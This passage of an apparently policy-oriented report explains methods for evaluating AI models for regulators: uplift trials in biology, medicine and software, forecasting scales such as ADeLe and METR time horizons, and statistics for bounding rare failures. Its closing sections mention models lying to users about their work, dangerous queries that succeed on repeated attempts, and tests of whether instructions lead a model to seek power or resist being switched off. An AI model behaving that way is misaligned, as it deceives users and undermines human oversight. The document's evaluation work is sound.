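The studies measured different outcomes, which explains much of the difference in their results. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to questions, so a participant could get the mark by copying a correct answer from a model. In Active Site's laboratory study, participants also had to recognise a correct answer, carry it out by hand, notice when something went wrong and work out why. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to follow in writing.

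In one exception among the eight sets of tasks, the AI group did no better than the control group, at 53% against 58%. Everyone working on this set received the main scientific paper on the subject, which Zhang and colleagues suggest turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, AI helped novices on the other sets partly by finding information, and the value of that help depends on how hard the information is to find without AI. Missing instructions in the participants' prompt and refusals by some models also affected this set, so the result doesn't confirm that explanation.

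Novices using AI often did worse than the models alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models score between 55% and 61% on the virology test without a human. That is about twice what the novices scored with AI. Some of the gap exists because these models are newer than the ones the novices used, but Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on most of their benchmarks with the models of the time. They also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This implies that uplift could grow even if the models don't improve, as people learn to trust them on such questions. Almost 90% of the participants gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

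Britain's AI Security Institute also measured written plans. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Writing a feasible protocol is closer to causing harm than answering exam questions is, but this measure doesn't test whether people can carry the protocol out.

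Hands-on trials of easier tasks can also produce results that favour AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a harmless three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

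The staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. After second attempts, four people in the AI group had finished. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but the attempts it describes add up to two. With five people in a group, that difference is 20 percentage points, as large as many of the effects researchers might hope to find.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good task is one that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise AI has little room to help. The Active Site trial used such tasks, but hardly anyone could complete them with AI either. Active Site had planned for about a fifth of the control group to succeed. A task of that difficulty would be more informative, but researchers can only find one by first trying candidate tasks on enough people. Scoring each step of the work separately also helps,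 because it shows where people fail.

### Why the result from 2025 has aged

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, looking for an explanation of Active Site's null result other than the obvious one, that laboratory work takes skill no text can convey. Their analysis, from the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, appeared in November 2026 and concentrates on the task of assembling DNA.

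Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 got as far as requesting materials for this task, and 12 finished it. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did. The original trial's results had suggested that most people failed at the lab work, because 56 of the 60 were counted as having requested the right materials. But many people had requested several materials, only some of which were right.

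The models' mistakes therefore account for part of the low success rate, but they may not account for the whole difference between 41% and the 21% calculated from the original count, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. Choosing materials was a problem a model could have solved on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also coped much worse with badly written prompts, the kind a beginner is likely to write. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

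The null result is therefore a poor guide to models of late 2026. The models tested gave bad advice at a step on which all later steps depended, and newer models give better advice at that step. It is unknown whether this is enough to make more novices succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the advice but not what novices would do with it, and in November 2026 they still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future studies.

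After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected a small change, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. They may have relied too heavily on that result, after earlier relying too heavily on benchmarks.

Other evidence suggests that hands-on work still limits what AI can contribute. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers are trained scientists doing legitimate work, so the finding applies only loosely to novices.

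The control group's result should stay accurate for longer than the AI group's, because the share of novices who can do this work without AI, 6.6% in this trial, will not change much as models improve. Experts disagreed widely about that share before the trial. A later trial could compare its own control group with the 6.6% figure to check that the participants and tasks are similar.

### Patients and programmers

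Trials in medicine and software have also found a gap between what a model can do and what people achieve with it.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., University of Oxford, 2025) tested 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read short descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten written by doctors. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home.

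When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, participants often left out important symptoms. The models suggested a relevant condition in around two-thirds of the conversations, but usually among other suggestions, and people often failed to pick it out. Scores on matching questions from a medical exam benchmark did not predict these failures. Simulations in which a second AI model played the patient did not predict them either, because the simulated patients did better than the real ones. This matters to regulators because simulated users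 are an obvious way to save money on uplift trials.

This trial, like Active Site's, used models that are now old, and a newer model might ask about the missing symptoms. The result is still evidence against approving a medical chatbot on its exam scores alone.

In METR's best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 software developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. This design needs far fewer people than Active Site's because every developer works under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out.

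The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger cuts, of 39% and 38%. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Researchers who want to validate a test therefore can't rely on asking users whether a model helped them.

In February 2026 METR published early results from a second trial, which had begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR did not consider either figure reliable. Some developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had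 held back tasks for the same reason.

AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, and began changing the design. Other fields may face the same difficulty as AI becomes a normal part of work, because the people still willing to work without it will be increasingly unusual.

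### Claude Mythos and practical hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had made a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence for that leap and compared the gains on tests with gains in practice.

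The review distinguished finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. It concluded that Mythos was a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

A single cybersecurity score would hide this distinction, and the two results call for different responses. A model that is much better at exploitation makes known but unfixed flaws more dangerous, so software companies have to release fixes faster. A model that is much better at finding flaws would also put software at risk that everyone had believed safe.

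The review was not a trial, and the number of flaws a company reports finding with a new model depends partly on how much code the model searched, how much computing time it had and whether anyone had searched the same code with an older model. To measure the gain from the new model, researchers could give comparable teams the same software and budget, and have some use the new model and others its predecessor. Computer security is one of the easier fields for such a trial because defenders can look for flaws in their own software and repair what they find.

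### What trials cannot show

A trial that fails to find an effect may simply be too small. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁ at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but detecting a doubling of the control group's success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. Ruling out a small risk is even harder. If none of the 77 people with AI had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4%, which would matter if thousands of people tried.

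Measuring progress on individual steps gives more information per person, because more people reach the early steps. But this outcome is further from the harm, since someone who gets two steps further and then fails has not built anything.

Participants may also need more time to learn how to use the models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although one could have helped the model diagnose a problem. Some participants hardly used the models. However, the heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have raised the success rate. The article for METR adds that other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial that starts soon after a release will miss those tools, but waiting for them means testing a model that others have already overtaken. Two new models were added to the Active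 Site trial while it was running.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. The success rates could therefore be too low or too high for conditions outside the trial, and nobody yet knows which.

Each trial also covers only one kind of threat. Active Site studied novices working alone on established procedures. A finding that AI gives novices little help does not show that it gives experts little help. A team of trained biologists using AI to design something new would pose a different and possibly greater danger, and METR expects trials of such teams to be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define when the work has never been done.

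Romero-Severson and colleagues make safety the most important requirement of a trial task. It must not involve or create hazardous materials, even if a participant makes a likely mistake. Researchers therefore cannot measure directly whether people can make a weapon. Every trial uses a harmless stand-in, and someone has to judge how well success with the stand-in predicts success with the real thing. Most of the forecasters thought that success in Active Site's tasks would be strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus, but no one can ethically run the trial that would test this. Uplift trials also do not measure the danger that a model will act on its own, because they compare groups of people and that danger does not depend on a person asking for help.

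## Predicting success on new tasks

Uplift trials come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know, but each one takes months and covers a handful of tasks. People will use a new model for thousands of tasks that nobody has tested, and a benchmark average is not enough to predict how well it will do on them. If a model gets 80% of a set of mathematics problems right, that figure gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest, and it may not apply to another set at all.

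ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is the most developed attempt at better forecasts. It appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a year after the group's preprint (2025). The researchers rate tasks and models on the same scales, so they can compare a model's abilities with the demands of a task it has never attempted.

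### Rating the tasks

Eleven of the 18 scales cover thinking skills, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person, which make it harder without calling for more skill.

Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability at all, to 5 or more. In one puzzle, a child looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are supposed to correspond to how rare an ability is among people. A group of 10ˡ people should have a better than 95% chance of including at least one who can do a task at level l. For level 3 the group has 1,000 people, which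 implies that about three in a thousand could do the task.

Rating 16,108 items (single questions or problems) from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks took almost 290,000 ratings, so the researchers had GPT-4o apply written guides with three examples for each level. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each item. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The preprint calls this figure an index of agreement in one place and a rank correlation in another. A separate figure, "unguessability", is the chance of getting an item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

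The ratings show whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim, even before anyone runs a model on it. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several benchmarks for reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish a good model from a very good one.

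### Scoring the models

To score a model on one ability, the researchers group the items by their level on that scale and drop any item that rates higher on another scale. They then plot the share of items the model gets right at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Llama 3.1 405B has an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on roughly 3,800 items, of which it answered 62% correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items would lower the average to below 40% without changing the success rate at each difficulty level or the ability score.

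The principal-component index in the European proposal lacks this stability, because its weights depend on which models are in the table. If the regulator adds ten new models and recalculates, every old model's total changes. An ADeLe score uses only the model's own results. Zhou and colleagues mention two earlier studies, published only months apart, that looked for the main factors behind models' scores. One found three factors and the other found a single general one, most likely because they sampled different models. A regulator could freeze the principal-component formula, but it would have to recalculate the weights whenever it replaced a saturated benchmark.

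ADeLe scores do depend on which benchmarks the researchers happened to include, since these determine which items remain once the researchers drop those that rate higher on another scale. The strongest models still get many of the hardest items right, so the researchers assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and draw the curve towards that point. Scores above 5 are therefore partly extrapolations, including several of the ability scores for OpenAI's o1.

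### From abilities to a probability

Zhou and colleagues give a small example with four abilities instead of 18. A model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. It should therefore fail, and the shortfall explains why. It would probably succeed if its developer raised the second ability to 5, or if the task were changed to demand less of that ability.

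To turn this into a probability, the researchers' simplest method applies an S-shaped function to the gap between each ability a and demand d:

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

For the four abilities in the example, this gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and there are several ways to combine them into one prediction. Taking the lowest value, 12%, fits the intuition that one missing ability is enough to cause failure. The plain average is 67%, which would predict success. The geometric mean (multiply the four and take the fourth root) is 52%, close to even odds. Zhou and colleagues tried several averages of this kind on the full set of scales, and even the best-calibrated one was off by about 11 percentage points on average.

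The researchers get better results from an assessor, a small statistical model that learns from past results how demands affect success. Theirs is a random forest, a set of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to an item, such as whether its demand for logical reasoning is above 3, and produces an estimate of the chance of success. The forest then averages these estimates. Its inputs are the 18 demands and the unguessability figure. The researchers train a separate forest for each AI model, which takes about four seconds once the ratings exist.

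A regulator would therefore have to run a new model on the rated items before forecasting anything about it. Zhou and colleagues offer a reduced set of 6,179 items that produces nearly the same ability scores.

### Discrimination and calibration

The researchers tested their assessors on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They used two measures, and an assessor can do well on one and badly on the other.

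Discrimination is how well the assessor separates the items a model will get right from those it will get wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1.

Calibration is whether the probabilities are correct as numbers. Of all the items to which an assessor gives a 70% chance, the model should get about 70% right. To measure this, researchers sort the forecasts into groups, find the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share the model actually got right, and average the gaps:

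calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |forecast_g − actual_g|

Here n_g is the number of items in group g and N is the total. An assessor that predicted the model's overall average for every item would have almost no calibration error on familiar items, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would never rank one item above another.

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others that work from the text of the question. One uses standard numerical representations of the words. The other is a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, given 300 hours of extra training on a graphics processor to predict success. The table gives AUROC, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate AI models.

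| What the assessor had to forecast | Demand ratings | Word representations | Retrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than the retrained language model does, but they gain an advantage that grows as the items become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the word representations do slightly worse than chance, probably because they had learned quirks of particular benchmarks.

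These results are weaker than the figure usually quoted for the method. Microsoft, whose researchers co-wrote the paper, reports in its summary *ADeLe* about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the preprint, predictions for those two models have AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, so the 88% is probably an AUROC and not a share of correct forecasts. The AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. The distinction between AUROC and accuracy matters because a forecaster with no skill can still have high accuracy. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so a forecaster who always predicted success would be 71% accurate.

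The decline is steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For o1, the AUROC falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. This figure is more relevant to a regulator because the leading models now reason this way. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in their collection, which doesn't cover every combination of demands and has too few items hard enough for strong models. If they are right, adding more and harder items would reduce the decline.

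Whether the forecasts are good enough depends on the decision. A regulator that acts when a probability passes 50% can tolerate an average error of about four percentage points. A regulator that acts at 1%, because a miss would be catastrophic, needs to distinguish 1% from 4%. No one has shown that these assessors can do that.

With only six of the 19 inputs, the assessor's average AUROC on new benchmarks is 0.74, almost the same as with all 19. The six include logical reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, and unguessability. Zhou and colleagues also trained an assessor only on how unusual, how long and how guessable each item was. Its AUROC was 0.74 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new benchmarks. Much of the apparent forecasting skill on familiar tasks therefore comes from features such as the number of answer options.

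### Deciding what counts as a general-purpose model

The method has already entered the discussion of the EU AI Act. The systemic-risk category applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines partly as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another of the outside studies for the Joint Research Centre, uses ADeLe to make that definition measurable. Several of the paper's contributors also worked on ADeLe.

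Burden and colleagues begin with 14 cognitive abilities and keep the four that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search;
- understanding and expressing ideas;
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

A model gets a score for each, and the regulator either averages the scores or counts how many pass a minimum. The choice of average can make a large difference when a model's scores are uneven. For scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 4, the geometric mean is 3.3, and the harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) is 2.5. But the 15 models in the study have fairly even scores, so for most of them the three averages differ by less than 0.1. Burden and colleagues think the arithmetic mean may be reasonable because it is the simplest.

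The threshold matters much more. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.0 or 3.5, four pass at 4.0 and only o1 passes at 4.5. Burden and colleagues decline to recommend a threshold, but write that 4.0 seems to capture the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, so it would fail. Llama 3.1 405B would also fail, at 3.73, while a DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters would pass, at 4.13. The DeepSeek model probably does better because the four abilities exclude knowledge, where size helps most, and include reasoning, which DeepSeek specifically trained it for.

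Even the lowest of these thresholds, 3.0, is hard to reconcile with Recital 98 of the Act, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The threshold would exclude both GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averages 2.30, and Llama 3.2 11B, which averages 2.63.

Burden and colleagues would like to replace GPT-4o's difficulty ratings with evidence from people. On their scale, about one person in 1,000 could do a task at level 3 and one in 100,000 a task at level 5. Researchers could check the lower levels with a few dozen answers per item, but checking level 5 directly would take something like 100,000 participants. Burden and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to the easier levels and extending it, or recruiting experts for the hardest items. The result would also depend on whom researchers recruited, since a physics problem that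 almost no one in the general population can solve may be routine for engineers.

Burden and colleagues write that ADeLe "routinely" achieves an AUROC of 0.85 or more. In the preprint's results, it reaches that level for five of the 15 models on familiar tasks, one on new tasks and none on new benchmarks. These results weaken the case for using ADeLe alone as a legal test, although a rough ability profile may be enough to decide whether a model is general.

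### What the ratings miss

ADeLe is a validated predictive evaluation, but it predicts whether a model will answer a text question correctly. Few of its items require a model to act over many steps, use tools or respond to a changing situation, as a cyber attack would. A correct answer also doesn't necessarily enable someone to cause harm, as Active Site's laboratory work with novices showed.

The rating method could still be useful for dangerous tasks. An expert could rate the demands of a step in making a weapon and compare them with a model's abilities to forecast whether it would succeed, without having any model or person carry out the step. To trust the forecast, a regulator would need to see that the method works on harmless tasks of the same kind, such as long laboratory or hacking exercises.

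GPT-4o has to rate the demands of problems that it can't solve, and its errors on these may be larger than on the sample that people checked. A newer model might rate them more accurately, but if it applied the rating guides differently, the levels would shift and scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

The newest models in the preprint, o1 and DeepSeek's small reasoning models, are now old. o1 got 84% of the items right, so current models would probably leave few wrong answers for an assessor to learn from. Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as impossible to saturate. That may be true of the scales, but models can still saturate the items. They propose a second guide for levels 5 to 10 that would apply only to items the first guide rates 5 or above, so earlier scores would remain valid.

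ADeLe also measures only capability. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, mentions propensities as a future extension.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is a simpler scale for the same purpose. METR asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

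P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The time horizon is the same idea as an ADeLe ability score, but with one demand instead of 18. One of ADeLe's scales is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs.

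A single number in hours is easy to explain, and a legislator could write it into a rule, but it relies on the assumption that tasks become harder for AI at a steady rate as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator that set its threshold by extending an early trend could badly misjudge when models would reach it.

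The human times are uncertain too. Some tasks had only a few human attempts, and METR had to estimate the times for others because nobody succeeded at them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that these problems barely affect the rate of growth, with the estimated doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation tested. But the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical skilled people by about as much as individuals differ from one another.

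*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

The 50% success rate is another choice. A much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but a hospital needs a much higher one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon for 99% reliability would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

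### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

METR has struggled to find tasks that are long enough. The larger set introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) already contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR described the set as nearly saturated. The November update added longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. To estimate how long one such task takes a person, METR needs skilled people to spend several working days on it, and one person's time is a poor guide to other people's.

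The tasks also need answers that a computer can check, and much real work doesn't have them. Code, for example, can pass every test and still be too untidy to use. METR found in earlier research that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when an automatic test marked it.

OpenAI's records of its own research provide a rough check on how well METR's time horizons predict success on other tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these two figures gives a horizon of a little over two hours, compared with METR's estimate of 27 hours. A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, and OpenAI's success rates and task lengths are both estimates, but those errors alone are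 unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that forecasts based on them greatly overstate what models can do in practice. The evidence that there is a gap between benchmarks and practice now is stronger than the evidence that it will keep growing. The same calculation with OpenAI's figures for March gives a horizon of about 50 minutes, so the horizon on real work seems to have doubled roughly every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still very fast. A regulator might conclude that a horizon on checkable tasks gives early warning of what models will be able to do in ordinary work, perhaps a year or more ahead.

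Real tasks are also hard for reasons other than their length. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. A single time horizon averages over these differences, which a profile covering several demands might predict.

METR has begun to include tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A regulator may learn more about research ability from results like these than from another coding score, but staff have to mark the work, so the test is slower to repeat and its results are easier to dispute.

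## Estimating how often a model will misbehave in use

ADeLe and METR's time horizons forecast what a model can do. Before a release, a regulator also needs to know how often the model will do something it shouldn't, such as lying to a user about its work or explaining how to make a poison. A test of a few hundred questions can easily miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, but a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 100 of them daily.

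### What a clean run of tests establishes

If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, a regulator needs enough tests that a model with that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − p) is very close to p when p is small, so

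n ≈ 3 / p.

It therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The rule also gives the rarest behaviour that a sample is likely to contain. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%.

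If one test fails, the developer needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same limit of 1 in 10,000. It can't discard the failed run and start again. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses on average has a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 tests in a single run, but a 23% chance of passing all of them at least once in five runs. A regulator should therefore ask how many runs the developer made.

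The tests also have to be independent. A hundred answers to each of 300 prompts make 30,000 tests, but they give little information about any other prompt. And a person, or more often another AI model, has to recognise the failures. If the grader misses half the failures, the developer needs twice as many tests.

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real use consists of long tasks with software tools, on which the model fails 10% of the time, and the tests contain only ordinary chats. The model could pass all 30,000 tests and still fail in one of every 1,000 real uses, ten times the limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

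### Certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing a legal certificate on a statistical limit of this kind. The regulator publishes the highest failure probability it will accept, δ, and the range of inputs the limit applies to, ε. For a car's emergency braking system, that range might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The developer samples inputs from the range, measures how the system responds and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ. Other testers can repeat the procedure without looking inside the model.

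Under the proposal, the regulator must decide openly how much risk is acceptable, and that decision is kept separate from measuring the risk. Levy and Perl find that no major regulatory framework for AI has set a figure for acceptable risk. They are referring mainly to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or policing, which are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. How to measure the risk is also unsettled, and *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, describes quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open area of research.

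Levy and Perl would use two existing tools. The first, RoMA, makes many small random changes to one input and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these confidence scores follow a bell curve, RoMA can use the curve to estimate the chance of an error that never occurred in the sample. The second, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality:

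true average ≤ measured average + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Here n is the number of inputs and α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The inequality holds for almost any data, but its bound is very loose for rare events. Even with no observed failures, lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 150 million inputs, compared with 30,000 under the 3/p rule.

For the braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and suggest 99% confidence. The same formula then requires more than two billion billion images. The aviation limit is a rate per hour but the tools measure failures per image, so the regulator would also have to convert one into the other. Levy and Perl report no measurements from a real braking system.

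When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the confidence scores often did not follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl would then not issue a certificate unless the developer narrowed the range of inputs or checked every possible input, which is impractical for a large model. RoMA's estimate was still close in one such test, at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%, but that error of 0.17 percentage points is 17 times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A regulator of language models would probably do better to count failures and apply the 3/p rule, which doesn't require a bell curve. RoMA also covers only random variation, so a certificate based on it would not apply to deliberate attacks.

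The certificate lapses when the developer materially updates the system or when people start using it differently. Levy and Perl suggest dividing the permitted risk among conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. Weighting failure rates in the same way shows how a change in use can put a model over the limit. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 chats and once in 1,000 agent tasks, and the limit is 10 failures in 100,000 uses. If agent tasks are 5% of its use, the overall rate is about 6 in 100,000, which meets the limit. If their share rises to 20%, the rate becomes about 21 in 100,000 and the model exceeds the limit. The regulator would need regular figures on how people use the model to know when to require a new test.

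### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses 99 times may succeed on the hundredth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such failures by estimating the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. Small probabilities add up over many queries or an attacker's repeated attempts. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 63%.

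Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample rises with the number of queries, n, in a roughly regular way:

−log(highest probability) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ

Researchers estimate the constants c and k from the ten most failure-prone queries and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

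To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

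Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular sentence, which researchers with the right access can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment, researchers generated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The typical error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the method needed at least 100 answers to each query.

Jones and colleagues also used 100,000 sets of instructions and multiple-choice questions to test whether a business's instructions could lead a model to seek power or resist being switched off. When no instructions in the small sample had made the model favour the bad answer to a question, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from its behaviour in open-ended work.

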